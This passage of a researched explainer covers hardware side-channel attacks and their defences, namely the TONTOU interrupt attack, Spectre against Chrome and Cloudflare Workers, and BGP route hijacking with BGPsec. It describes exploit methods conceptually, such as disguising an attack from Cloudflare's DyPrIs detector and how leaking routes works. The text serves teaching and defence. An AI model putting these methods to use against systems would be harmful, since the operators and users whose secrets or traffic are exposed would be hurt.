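Many of these defences clean the predictor or isolate part of it, then rely on it staying clean until the kernel makes a prediction. In *TONTOU* ("time of neutralization to time of use"), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented in August 2026, Trujillo and Yan showed that an attacker can use the unavoidable gap between these two events.

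Some defences clean only once, when the kernel takes over, and the gap can be long because the kernel may run a lot of code before it reaches a vulnerable jump. AMD's saferet cleans before every return, which leaves a gap of two instructions that typically run within tens of nanoseconds, as MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains.

Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to exploit the gap. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work and run a short piece of kernel code, for example when a key is pressed or a timer goes off. Any program can set a timer with nanosecond precision. The kernel code that handles an interrupt contains jumps and calls, which change the state of the predictor. If an interrupt arrives just after the cleaning, the predictor is no longer clean when the kernel resumes its work. Designers had regarded interrupts as harmless because the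 code that handles them belongs to the kernel.

On Intel chips, the interrupt code alone is enough to cause wrong predictions, because it leaves much the same record of recent jumps each time it runs. If one interrupt arrives shortly before a training jump and another shortly before the victim's jump, the predictor can fail to distinguish the two jumps and use the training jump's prediction for the victim's. On AMD chips, Trujillo and Yan combined the interrupt with Inception. The nonexistent calls now occur during the interrupt, so they put the attacker's address on the return list after saferet has put the safe one there.

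The team tested four processors with their default defences on. They first measured how often they could make an interrupt arrive during a chosen system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. They then counted how often the processor made the wrong prediction they were trying to cause.

| Processor | Defence under attack | Interrupts during the chosen system call, at best | Wrong predictions |
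|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 (Ryzen 7 4700G) | saferet | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 (EPYC 9124) | saferet | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh (Xeon Gold 5220R) | Clearing the record of jumps in software | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake (Ultra 9 285H) | Isolating the record of jumps in hardware | 45% | 0.22% |

A rate of 0.75% is useful to an attacker who can try 100,000 times, because it gives about 750 successes. The rate for Zen 4 was zero because Inception, in the form used here, can't overwrite the top of that chip's return list. Trujillo and Yan think that a later version of Inception might get around this. They also tested Raptor Lake, an older Intel chip with the same hardware defence as Arrow Lake, and got no wrong predictions. Intel appears to have built the defence differently in the two generations.

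The team developed a complete attack only on Zen 2. Linux loads its kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so the attack first had to find the kernel, which it did in all 10 attempts, taking a median of 548 seconds. It then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at 5.47 bytes a second, with an accuracy of 91.97%. In a separate test of 10 attempts, it found the file with the root password hash 5 times. These attempts took 18 minutes on average.

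At 5.47 bytes a second, reading a gigabyte would take almost six years, so the attacker has to know what to look for. A 32-byte encryption key takes about six seconds. If each byte independently has a 92% chance of being right, the whole key will be right in about 7% of readings. An attacker would therefore read it several times and compare the results.

The obvious fix is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends. Trujillo and Yan expect this to work for saferet. On older Intel chips it could help an attacker, because the usual way of clearing the record leaves it in the same state every time, and the attack depends on two records matching. The instruction that Intel introduced after Training Solo should help on newer chips. Blocking interrupts during the gap might be feasible for saferet, though it is not known how much this would slow the computer. It would be impractical for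 defences that clean the predictor only on entry to the kernel, since the computer could not respond to its keyboard, network or timers whenever the kernel was running.

The three chip designers that Trujillo and Yan informed responded differently. AMD planned a patch for Linux, which MIT News reports has since come out. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected but attributes the problem to software, specifically the way Linux implements saferet. Intel paid the researchers a bonus under its bug bounty programme but decided no new defence was necessary. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) classes the behaviour with attacks that its existing guidance covers, and states that Intel has seen no real-world, end-to-end attack on its processors. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, called the technique "passive leakage" and told the researchers that it does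 not actively protect against that.

The experiments partly support Intel's position. On its chips, the team added the vulnerable code to the kernel themselves and widened the gap by having the kernel copy 8,192 bytes in it. A real attack would need suitable code that is already in Linux. But Trujillo and Yan point out that earlier research has found such code, that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts, and that Linux's default defences do not stop the technique. Nobody has yet turned it into a full attack on Intel's chips, and as long as that remains true, declining to fix it is a defensible use of engineering time.

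Researchers have continued to find new Spectre attacks. In September 2026, VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a variant 2 attack on compilers that produce machine code while a program is running. Browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel use such compilers (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The attack can leak the root password hash from a Linux machine in minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*).

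New families of processor are also vulnerable to Spectre. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major variants on chips from SiFive and T-Head, and read kernel memory on one of the chips at 338 bytes a second. Software defences written for Intel, AMD and Arm chips do not carry over directly, so some of the past eight years' work has to be redone.

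### What protection costs, and who turns it down

The slowdown from a defence against variant 2 depends heavily on how often the computer applies it. Trujillo and colleagues measured the effect of wiping the whole predictor each time the kernel takes over, which happens constantly. The defence against VMScape requires a similar wipe, but only when control passes from a virtual machine to an ordinary program on the host. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1% for that defence. For the repairs after Retbleed, the table below uses figures from *Retbleed*, a web page about the attack. SecurityWeek reported a slowdown of up to 28% for the same repairs, so these numbers depend on the tests as well as the defence.

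| Defence | Attack it addresses | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the predictor on every entry to the kernel (AMD Zen 1 and 2) | Inception | 93.1% to 239.2% |
| Repairs for Intel chips | Retbleed | 39% |
| Repairs for AMD chips | Retbleed | 14% |
| Wiping the predictor between a virtual machine and a host program | VMScape | About 1% |
| Microcode update for Intel chips | Branch Privilege Injection | Within normal variation on standard tests |

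The last figure is Intel's own. In *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel acknowledges that artificial tests, such as making one system call after another, may show a larger effect, but argues that these tests do not resemble real work.

People who run computers can decide how much of this to accept. Starting Linux with the setting `mitigations=off` disables all the optional defences against Spectre and similar flaws. That may be reasonable for a machine that runs only its owner's trusted programs, such as a computer in a closed research cluster, but it would be reckless for a cloud server that runs strangers' code. Since 2025, Linux has also let operators decide separately whether to protect the kernel from programs, programs from one another, the host from virtual machines, virtual machines from one another, and tasks that share a processor core from one another. An operator who runs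 no virtual machines can skip the protections for them without knowing what individual defences such as retpoline or saferet do.

For operators who want more protection than the default, Linux offers a stricter defence against Retbleed on affected AMD chips, which wipes the branch predictor. Phoronix tested it alongside the default in *Following Retbleed, The Combined CPU Security Mitigation Impact For AMD Zen 2*.

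Suppliers sometimes decide for their users whether to trade protection for speed. Linux and Windows switched from retpoline to eIBRS, a faster defence that turned out to have a hole. In 2024 Linux's developers declined to add a defence against GhostRace, a form of variant 1 that gets around the locks tasks use to take turns, because it would slow the system. Xen published a defence but left it off by default. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed with Intel to drop the Spectre protections from the software that runs calculations on Intel's graphics chips. The two companies judged that the kernel's protections were enough, and the change could increase speed by up to 20%.

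Such decisions are easier to defend when someone has weighed the performance loss against a specific threat. In 2025, Intel told customers who had previously left Spectre variant 2 out of their plans that Branch Privilege Injection gave them nothing new to consider. That is sound advice for operators who left it out after thinking about who could run code on the machine. Many more have probably never considered the question and use the default setting.

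### Attacks outside the laboratory

In May 2025, more than seven years after Spectre became public, Intel said it knew of no real-world exploits of this kind of flaw. Dark Reading's *Researchers Devise New Speculative Execution Attacks Against Some Intel, AMD CPUs* reported that Intel and AMD had made similar statements about Retbleed in 2022. The internet company Cloudflare, which runs many customers' code on shared machines, found no signs of active exploitation over three years, according to The Hacker News (2026).

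However, usable attack programs have existed outside universities. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. They appeared to come from a commercial tool for testing a company's defences, and there was no evidence that criminals had used them.

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than it would be for most flaws. Spectre only reads memory, and the victim program keeps running correctly, so an attack is less obvious than one that encrypts a company's files. A careful attacker could steal a password this way and log in with it, and investigators might never learn how the password got out. Chipmakers also have a commercial interest in reassuring their customers, although a false denial would damage them if an attack were later discovered.

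The defences arguably work. Researchers usually tell manufacturers about a flaw months before publishing it. AMD and Intel learned of TONTOU in February 2026 and had until August to respond, so a criminal who copied the published attack would often have found the target already fixed. The original 2018 attacks worked on nearly every fast processor, but they no longer work on machines with current defences. The attacks that still work tend to require detailed study of a particular generation of chips.

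The other reading is that attackers have easier routes. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Retbleed* that the attack of that name is extremely laborious, takes specialist knowledge, and requires the attacker to be able to run a program on the machine already. An attacker who can do that can look for an ordinary kernel bug instead. A good one gives full control of the computer, including the power to change data, while Spectre leaks only a few bytes or kilobytes of memory a second, which the attacker then has to interpret. Attackers who can't yet run a program on the machine can try to get a password with a phishing email.

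The history of the defences partly supports the second reading. Branch Privilege Injection worked on fully updated machines across six generations of Intel chips before anyone reported it. If good defences were all that held attackers back, some should have used such a long opening, but no known attack did. The defences also affect which routes are easier, however. Without them, a web page might again be able to read passwords from a visitor's browser at kilobytes a second, and Spectre would be much more attractive to attackers relative to a kernel bug or a fraudulent email. The record is therefore a weak argument for turning the defences off on machines that run untrusted code. Imperfect defences may be enough while attackers have easier options, but this could change if those options became scarce or if finding and building a Spectre attack took much less expert work.

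## Spectre where strangers' code shares one process

Processors and operating systems mostly defend one process against another, and do little when the attacker's code and the secret share a process and its address space. Browsers used to run scripts from different websites in the same process, and some cloud services still run their customers' programs this way because it saves memory and time. Google stopped trying to protect secrets within a shared process and changed Chrome to give each website its own. Cloudflare kept thousands of customers in one process on Workers, its service for running small programs, and its engineers tried to make the leak too slow to be worth exploiting.

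### One website per process

Engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, accepted the V8 team's conclusion that a script can read everything in its own address space. Their *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* adds two practical reasons why taking clocks away would probably help little. A browser has so many clocks, including features that reveal the time only incidentally, that even listing them is difficult, and many legitimate applications need precise ones. Changing the compiler to produce fewer gadgets might help for a while, but the engineers thought a program as large as a browser would very likely always contain some.

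They chose Site Isolation, which runs each website in a separate process. An advertisement embedded from another site runs in a different process from the page around it. A script in the advertisement can still use Spectre to read its own process's memory, but that memory should no longer contain the page's secrets. The speed of the attack then matters much less, so the engineers expected to bring back some precise clocks they had withdrawn.

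Site Isolation was estimated to use about 10% more memory, and more than that on many Android devices. In 2018, Chrome 67 turned it on for all sites on desktop computers. According to Chromium, Chrome 77 applied it on Android only to sites that users log into, and only on devices with at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

Some gaps remain even on desktops. Two subdomains of the same site can share a process. When the engineers described the design, a page could also still load another site's images or videos into its own process. Site Isolation also depends on the processor and operating system to keep processes apart.

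### Why Cloudflare kept one process

Cloudflare Workers can run every customer's program in every Cloudflare location, and some locations have room for only a few machines. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that each machine therefore has to hold thousands of programs, with a couple of megabytes of memory for each. Many programs finish a task in a fraction of a millisecond, so one processor core may switch between thousands of customers in a second. Workers separates customers' programs with isolates, compartments that the V8 JavaScript engine provides within a process. Cloudflare estimates that giving each customer a separate process could easily multiply the processor time by ten.

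Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, got a similar result when they simulated a busy machine. Giving each program its own process made memory use 2 to 5 times higher and processor time 8 times higher. For one unusually demanding program, memory use rose by only 20% to 70% and processor time by about 60%. Chrome could accept separate processes more easily because a browser has far fewer sites open, and each usually does much more work than a typical Worker.

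Since March 2026, Cloudflare has also offered isolates for running code written by AI systems, according to *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing*. The company says isolates start around 100 times faster than typical containers, a common way of packaging cloud software, and use 10 to 100 times less memory.

### How Cloudflare slowed the attack

Cloudflare's engineers accepted that Spectre had no complete fix. They argued that slowing an attack gives the defender chances to slow it further, because a program that must run for hours is easier to detect, move or restart. They compared this with encryption, which an attacker could break by trying every key, but only after thousands of years.

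Workers accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, so an attacker can't directly use the processor's instructions for reading its precise timer or emptying the cache. The attacker can still push data out of the cache by reading a lot of other data.

The clock inside Workers moves forward only when a program communicates with the outside, so a program that checks the time before and after a Spectre attack reads the same time twice. Workers also has no parallel threads or memory shared between customers, which prevents a program from building its own clock by counting. But a program that serves web requests has to communicate, and it can ask another computer to time it. The network makes this timing less accurate, so the attacker has to repeat measurements and average them.

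Daily restarts change where data is in memory, so an attacker who hasn't finished has to find the secret again. An attack fast enough to finish between restarts can still succeed.

The most elaborate measure is a detector called Dynamic Process Isolation, or DyPrIs. It uses counters built into the processor to compare how many branches a program executes with how often the processor looks up the location of its code. A Spectre attack repeatedly runs a small piece of code with many branches, so its ratio of branches to lookups is high. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, Cloudflare moves the program into its own process. A harmless program still works after being moved, though less efficiently, so some false alarms are acceptable. In production tests, the detector flagged 0.61% of programs and added about 2% to the running cost.

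Moving a suspicious program takes other customers' secrets out of its address space. Until the program is moved, none of these measures stops the processor from reading another customer's data after a wrong guess.

### From 120 bits an hour to 12 bits a second

Schwarzl and colleagues' first attack, on a local copy of Workers, had an estimated top speed of 120 bits an hour. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the clock was on the same machine, the machine had no other load, and the team assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), a blog post about the study, argued that a real attack would probably be too slow to be interesting, because memory would change before the attacker could read it. The company did not want to rely on that argument, so it deployed the detector as well.

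The detector seemed to leave a large safety margin. An attacker could avoid it by repeating the telltale code less often, but the attack then leaked about 1 bit an hour. This slower attack also needed about 25,000 timing requests, more than the 10,000 after which Cloudflare planned to move a program to another machine.

In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues attacked the live service with its defences on, controlling both the attacking program and the victim program. They recovered a login token, a string that proves a user's identity to a website, from the victim's memory. The same method read test data at up to 12 bits a second, with an average accuracy of 99.16%.

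The attack succeeded partly because the limits on running time didn't work as intended. A program could normally compute for at most 30 seconds per request, but a feature for long-lived applications such as chats renewed the allowance whenever a message arrived. The team kept programs running for anywhere from 5 hours to more than 20. DyPrIs moved a suspicious program only after its run had finished, when the attacker already had the secret.

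The detector's measurement was also easy to distort. Messages to the outside clock made the processor run a lot of other code, which lowered the ratio of branches to code look-ups. The attack then looked like an ordinary program that communicates heavily.

In 2021 the researchers assumed that an attacker could get into the victim's process, but didn't show how. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen call this "quite trivial", because requesting the victim's program usually makes Workers start it in the same process as the attacker's.

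Timing was the hardest part. Reading from the cache is only nanoseconds faster than reading from main memory, while a remote clock can be wrong by a few milliseconds, roughly a million times as much. The 2021 attack compensated with 250,000 repetitions for each bit. The new attack used a known technique in which one cached item affects the speed of many later reads, which increased the time difference to about 400 microseconds. Repeating this made the difference large enough to measure, even with a clock about 1,200 kilometres away.

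The table shows what the three rates would mean for an attacker who could sustain them.

| Task | 1 bit an hour (2021, avoiding the detector) | 120 bits an hour (2021, fastest) | 12 bits a second (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 256-bit key | 10.7 days | 2 hours 8 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Searching through 1,000 bits to find it | 42 days | 8 hours 20 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Data read in one day | 3 bytes | 360 bytes | 130 kilobytes |

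The new rate is 360 times the old maximum, but DyPrIs could detect the 120-bit attack. A better comparison is with the version that avoided detection, and the new rate is 43,200 times that version's.

A 21-second reading of a 256-bit key would contain about two wrong bits on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole key right would be about 12%. Taking three readings and choosing the more common value for each bit would take 64 seconds and raise that chance to about 95%.

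These figures don't include the work of developing the attack. Two of the researchers worked at Cloudflare, and the team used internal tools to check some of its results, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

Cloudflare found no exploitation over three years. This is reassuring but only moderately strong evidence, because the detector that should have caught such an attack missed one.

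### What the old figure had measured

The figure of 120 bits an hour was the speed of the best attack that one team had built, in research done in 2019 and early 2020, not a limit on how fast the processor could leak. The comparison with encryption is misleading because the number of attempts needed to try every key depends on the key's length, while the time needed to read a bit through Spectre depends on the attacker's technique. Nobody had shown that a much faster technique was impossible.

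Better techniques were already public when the first study appeared in October 2021. Earlier that year, Google researchers had published a browser attack that read up to 60 bytes a second with a clock accurate only to a millisecond. Schwarzl and colleagues tried to adapt it to Workers but couldn't remove the right data from the cache using only a remote clock. In March 2021, another researcher, Dougall Johnson, had described a way around this. The attacker creates far more data than the cache can hold, then picks an item at random, which will almost certainly not be in the cache. The 2026 attack used both ideas.

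The service's time limits had also changed. In 2021, the default settings allowed a program only 50 milliseconds of computing, too little for the attack to work. By the time of the new research, a paying customer had 30 seconds, even without the feature that renewed the allowance. Longer limits are useful to customers, but each increase removed some of the protection assumed in the original measurement.

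Several defences also failed because the long-lived connection kept the program running, delayed the detector's response and carried the timing messages that disguised the attack. Multiplying the slowdown from each measure would therefore have greatly overstated their combined protection. Cloudflare had expected new attacks to take days or longer, leaving it time to prepare a defence, but an attack that reads a key in 21 seconds is too fast for that.

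The 2021 study had warned that a slow demonstration often needs only more engineering to become practical. That is a good reason to treat a measured attack rate as valid only for a limited time, and to repeat the measurement when techniques improve or the service relaxes its limits. Cloudflare eventually repeated the measurement, and its staff helped find the problem before any attacker is known to have used it.

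### Blocking access to the secret

Cloudflare had blocked the attack by the time the paper appeared. As part of its response, it improved DyPrIs so that the system no longer waits for a long-running program to finish. The company is also investigating whether frequent messages to a possible timer should count as a warning sign. Better detection makes an attack harder to sustain, but the secret remains readable until the detector responds. An attacker can also try to disguise the new warning signs. Schwarzl and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of the approach.

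The V8 Sandbox restricts which addresses a program can use. The attack had exploited a type check to make the processor use a number chosen by the attacker as a full 64-bit address. With the Sandbox, V8 replaces such addresses with shorter offsets from the start of the customer's own 8-gigabyte region, so choosing the number no longer lets the attacker reach another customer's data. Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that this stopped their attack. But V8's developers have not yet converted every type of object, and other customers' data is still in the same process, so another form of Spectre might still get outside the region and reach it.

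Memory protection keys deny access in hardware. The processor labels each page of memory with one of 16 keys and checks whether the running thread may use that key. In 2021 Schwarzl and colleagues judged the keys impractical for Workers because there were too few for thousands of programs. *TME-Box* (2024) raised the same objection. Cloudflare deployed them anyway in September 2025, letting many customers share each key.

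About 12 keys are available after V8 takes those it needs. If Cloudflare assigns them at random, a program has the wrong key for about 11 out of 12 other customers' regions, so the hardware blocks 92% of attempts to read across them. An attacker can't read the secrets in those regions, however long they wait, provided the processor checks the key before instructions whose results it will discard can use the data. Meltdown was possible because Intel's processors made a similar check too late.

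The other 8% is a serious gap if attackers can keep trying. In a process with 2,000 regions, each region shares its key with about 167 others. If an attacker could restart a program and get a new random key each time, 12 attempts would give about a 65% chance of matching a particular victim's key. An ordinary forbidden read stops the program and alerts Cloudflare, but a read during discarded work might do neither, because the processor normally cancels any error along with the work.

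Cloudflare partly closes this gap by placing regions next to each other and assigning keys in a fixed rotation. In *Safe in the sandbox*, Corry and Gupta consider an attacker who corrupts an array's size or position to read up to 32 gigabytes beyond the region. With 12 keys and 8-gigabyte regions, the next region with the same key starts 96 gigabytes away, so the hardware blocks every such attempt. An attacker who found another way to use full addresses could still reach a more distant region with a matching key.

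Separating every customer would require many more keys or separate processes. The design in *TME-Box* uses the processor's memory encryption and could support up to about 32,000 customers in one process, but Schwarzl and colleagues say its overhead for a service like Workers is unclear.

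## Why any network can claim any address, and why the full repair was not adopted

Cloudflare could change the defences of Workers by itself because it runs every machine the service uses. No single organisation runs the networks that use BGP. More than 77,600 independently run networks used it to exchange routes in March 2025, according to *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026). Any of them can announce a route to addresses that belong to someone else, a weakness engineers described in the 1990s. A standard published in 2017 would remove most of this weakness if every network used it, but a network gains little from adopting it until most of the others have too.

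### How networks learn where to send traffic

Phone companies, cloud providers, universities and many other organisations run the networks that make up the internet. In BGP, each of these networks is an autonomous system (AS), which is under one administration and has its own number. In 2008 YouTube was AS36561 and Pakistan Telecom was AS17557.

Each AS tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, it can reach. Addresses in the older format, still widely used, have 32 binary digits, and people write them as four numbers between 0 and 255. The notation for a prefix is the first address in the block, a slash, and the number of leading binary digits that all its addresses share. In 208.65.152.0/22, the first 22 digits are fixed and the other 10 can vary, so the block contains 2^10, or 1,024, addresses. A /24 contains 256 and a /25 contains 128, so a longer prefix is a smaller,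 more specific block.

Suppose network A holds a prefix and announces it to its neighbour B. The announcement includes an AS path, which at first contains only A's number. B adds its own number and passes the path "B A" to C, which passes on "C B A". A network that receives this can reach the addresses through C, and the path lists the networks the traffic should cross.

Most networks learn several routes to the same prefix and have to choose one. Their policies are private, so researchers use a standard model, which Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira explain in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013). In this model, a network prefers routes through customers, which pay it, then routes through peers, with which it exchanges traffic for free, and then routes through providers, which it has to pay. If several routes tie, it takes the one with the shortest AS path. It announces routes through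 its customers to all its neighbours, but announces routes through peers and providers only to its customers, because nobody else would pay it to carry that traffic.

Networks make this comparison only between routes to the same prefix. When a router has routes to two overlapping prefixes, it uses the more specific one, regardless of the path's length or which networks are on it. This lets a company route one office's traffic differently from the rest of its block. But anyone who announces a smaller block inside someone else's will also get all the traffic for the smaller block from every network that accepts the announcement.

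### The missing checks

Murphy (2006) described the protocol's weaknesses in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. BGP cannot check that an AS has the right to announce a prefix or that the path it announces is true. A network can therefore claim a direct connection to another network that it has never exchanged traffic with.

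BGP offers some protection for the connection between two neighbouring routers. Router software has to support a scheme in which both sides share a secret, which keeps outsiders from inserting or changing messages. Operators have to switch the scheme on, and it doesn't stop a neighbour from sending false information, since the neighbour knows the secret.

The third missing check is whether a network should have passed a route on. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, point out that BGP cannot prevent a network from announcing a real route to neighbours that should not receive it. Who should receive a route depends on business relationships, which announcements do not record.

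A false announcement can be identical in form to an honest one, and the message doesn't contain the facts a router would need to distinguish them. With Heartbleed, by contrast, OpenSSL had the information it needed to detect a false length but didn't make the comparison.

### Two hours in February 2008

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. Pakistan Telecom apparently did this by setting up a route inside its own network that discarded all traffic for the address range 208.65.153.0/24. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) reports that this range contained all of YouTube's web servers and the servers that translated its name into addresses. As long as the route stayed inside Pakistan Telecom's network, only people in Pakistan lost access.

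On 24 February Pakistan Telecom announced the route to its provider, PCCW Global, which passed it on to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what followed. RIPE NCC allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East and records BGP announcements from many networks.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 | Traffic reaches YouTube |
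| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, and PCCW passes it on | The /24 is more specific, so networks that accept it send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | Networks choose between two routes to the same prefix, and some return to YouTube |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | Networks that accept these smaller blocks return to YouTube |
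| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears an extra time in its paths | The false path is now longer, and more networks choose YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated | The hijack ends |

The false route reached its greatest extent in RIPE NCC's records within two minutes. YouTube needed 80 minutes to respond.

RIPE NCC's own network, AS3333, shows how much path length mattered. One false path it received, "3333 12859 3491 17557", and the path to YouTube it later used, "3333 3356 3549 36561", each contain four networks. The extra entry at 20:51 made the false path the longer of the two, and by 20:52 AS3333 had switched to the true one.

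Few networks accepted YouTube's two /25 blocks, which would otherwise have overridden the false /24 everywhere. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 112 of the networks that report to it had YouTube's /22, 105 had its /24 and only 21 had the /25 that RIPE NCC looked up. Many networks ignore blocks smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. The owner of a large block can therefore usually win back its traffic by announcing smaller blocks, but if a hijacker has announced a /24, the owner has no smaller block that most networks will accept.

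The records show announcements, not traffic, so they can't show how many people lost access. They do show that PCCW could have prevented the incident most easily, by accepting only the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom and its customers were entitled to announce. YouTube had no control over what PCCW accepted, and PCCW had much less reason to care because its own addresses weren't affected. *Pakistan hijacks YouTube* (2008) calls the failure fundamentally the same problem as a well-known incident in 1997, when AS7007 announced routes it should not have, and as other incidents in 2004 and 2006.

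### Hijacks, interceptions and leaks

Announcing a route to addresses without authority is a BGP hijack, even if the network does it by accident. The usual harm is an outage, as with YouTube, but a hijacker can also use the stolen addresses. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other network abuse, described a current case in December 2026 in *The NTT network that isn't NTT*. It found that AS214432, run from the UK, had taken the registered name "NTT-Communications-Corporation" in October, although it has no connection with the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. From 9 November, blocks of long-unused addresses reappeared in routing tables through this network, sometimes for only a few hours. They contained roughly 150,000 addresses, about 131,000 of them in two /16 blocks belonging to Siemens.

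The owners weren't using the addresses, so no website went down, which makes such a hijack easy to miss. Spamhaus sent notices on 12 November to Siemens, to the network that connected AS214432 to the internet, and to Cogent, the large carrier behind that network. None of them had replied by 4 December.

An interception is a hijack in which the attacker reads or alters the diverted traffic, and often forwards it to its real destination to avoid notice. Forwarding takes more skill, because the attacker must keep one working route to the victim while misleading other networks. Pilosov and Kapela presented a method for doing this at the Defcon security conference in August 2008. An attacker can also answer the traffic in the victim's place, as in the attack on the server software Virtualizor, where a hijacked route led to a malicious software update. Schulmann and colleagues note that attackers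 are harder to detect if they claim to be on the path to the rightful owner instead of claiming to be the owner, because the last network in the path is then correct.

In a route leak, a network passes a real route to the wrong neighbours, though the path it gives may be entirely accurate. For example, a small company that buys internet access from two large providers might mistakenly tell the second about all the routes it learned from the first. The second provider prefers routes through its customers, so it starts sending a large carrier's worth of traffic through the small company's connection, overloading it. Schulmann and colleagues report that a leak in June 2024 made Cloudflare's DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites, unavailable to some users. Leaks are usually mistakes, but a customer could cause one deliberately to see its provider's traffic.

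### Known since the 1990s

In 1996, the year before the AS7007 incident, the US government commissioned BBN Technologies to develop a more secure version of BGP, as Computerworld's *Fortifying BGP* (2003) recounts. The government was concerned that the protocol was becoming more vulnerable as the internet grew, and was not responding to any particular attack. Murphy's *BGP Security Analysis* (1999), an early draft of the 2006 document, already explained that BGP's designers had not built in protection against deliberate or accidental errors because the internet was less hostile then.

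Soon afterwards, Kent, Lynn and colleagues (2000) published BBN's design in *Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP)*. The design would let networks verify both the right to announce a prefix and the path of the announcement. Its designers tried to keep its use of processing power, bandwidth and storage low, because they saw that operators would otherwise reject it. Router makers still had not implemented it by 2003. Computerworld reported that people blamed routers' limited memory, the extra processing and the slump in the telecommunications industry.

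Routers now have far more memory, and the slump ended long ago. The remaining obstacle is that networks would have to change together, and no authority can order every network in the world to upgrade by a set date. A network could set its own deadline and reject unsigned routes after it. But if a tenth of today's networks missed that deadline, its customers would be unable to reach more than 7,700 networks. Those customers would complain, and many would move to a competitor that still accepted unsigned routes.

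Old and new versions therefore have to coexist, possibly for decades. Lychev and colleagues give the example of IPv6, the newer address format, which had been in deployment since at least 1999 and still ran alongside the old one when they wrote. Networks also differ in how easily they can change. RPKI is a much simpler protection that records who may announce a prefix. Wolff (2024) found in *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?* that its adoption depended on a network's region, size and line of business, and on how complicated its address holdings were.

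### Signing every step of the path

BGPsec, the successor to S-BGP, became a proposed IETF standard in September 2017. *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (Lepinski and Sriram, 2017) describes a system in which every network on a path adds a digital signature. Each network signs with a private key that only it holds, and others check the signature with the matching public key, which they get from a certificate in the RPKI.

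On the same path from A through B to C, A signs a message containing its prefix, its own number and B's number, and sends it to B. B checks the signature, adds its own number and C's, and signs the whole message, including A's signature. C can then verify that A announced the route to B and that B announced it to C.

Suppose that a dishonest network, M, wants to claim a direct connection to A. It needs a message in which A names M as the recipient, and only A can sign one. Copying the message that A sent to B doesn't help, because that signature covers B's number. M could still announce the prefix as its own, so BGPsec also needs a separate check on who may announce it.

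Even if every network used both, some problems would remain. The signatures prove that an announcement travelled along the path, but not that the data will follow it. Two networks that secretly cooperate can pass a signed message between them and appear to be neighbours. Signatures don't stop route leaks either, since the small company in the earlier example would sign the leaked routes truthfully. A separate kind of record, ASPA, deals with leaks by listing a network's providers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with such records at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier.

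The signatures make BGP much more work for routers. An ordinary message can announce many prefixes that share a path, and a router can send the same message to many neighbours. A BGPsec message can contain only one prefix, because a signature covering several would break if a network passed on only some of them. Each neighbour also needs its own message, because the signature covers the recipient's number. A network announcing 50 prefixes to 20 neighbours might send 20 ordinary messages, but it would have to sign and send 1,000 with BGPsec.

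The messages are also longer, because each network on the path adds 6 bytes of path data, 22 bytes that identify the key and give the signature's length, and a signature of about 70 bytes. A four-network path therefore takes about 400 bytes, compared with 16 bytes for four ordinary AS numbers. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) counted 1,614,288 prefixes in September 2026. If each had a four-network path, every neighbour sending a full set of routes would send about 650 megabytes of path data, including 6.5 million signatures. A router can save work by checking only the routes it would otherwise choose, as Lepinski and Sriram suggest, but it still needs much more memory and processing power than ordinary BGP requires.

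Operators who adopt BGPsec don't get its full protection at once, because it works only along an unbroken chain of networks that use it. If B has BGPsec and C doesn't, B has to remove the signatures and send C an ordinary message. When C passes the route to D, D can't restore the chain even if it has BGPsec, because the standard forbids adding signatures to a route that arrived without them. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, only about 6% of four-network paths would be signed all the way (0.5^4). Adoption wouldn't be random, though. Lepinski and Sriram expect it to start in small groups of neighbouring networks, which would then grow and merge. Until they merge, BGPsec would protect only routes that begin and stay inside one group.

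### What partial adoption would gain

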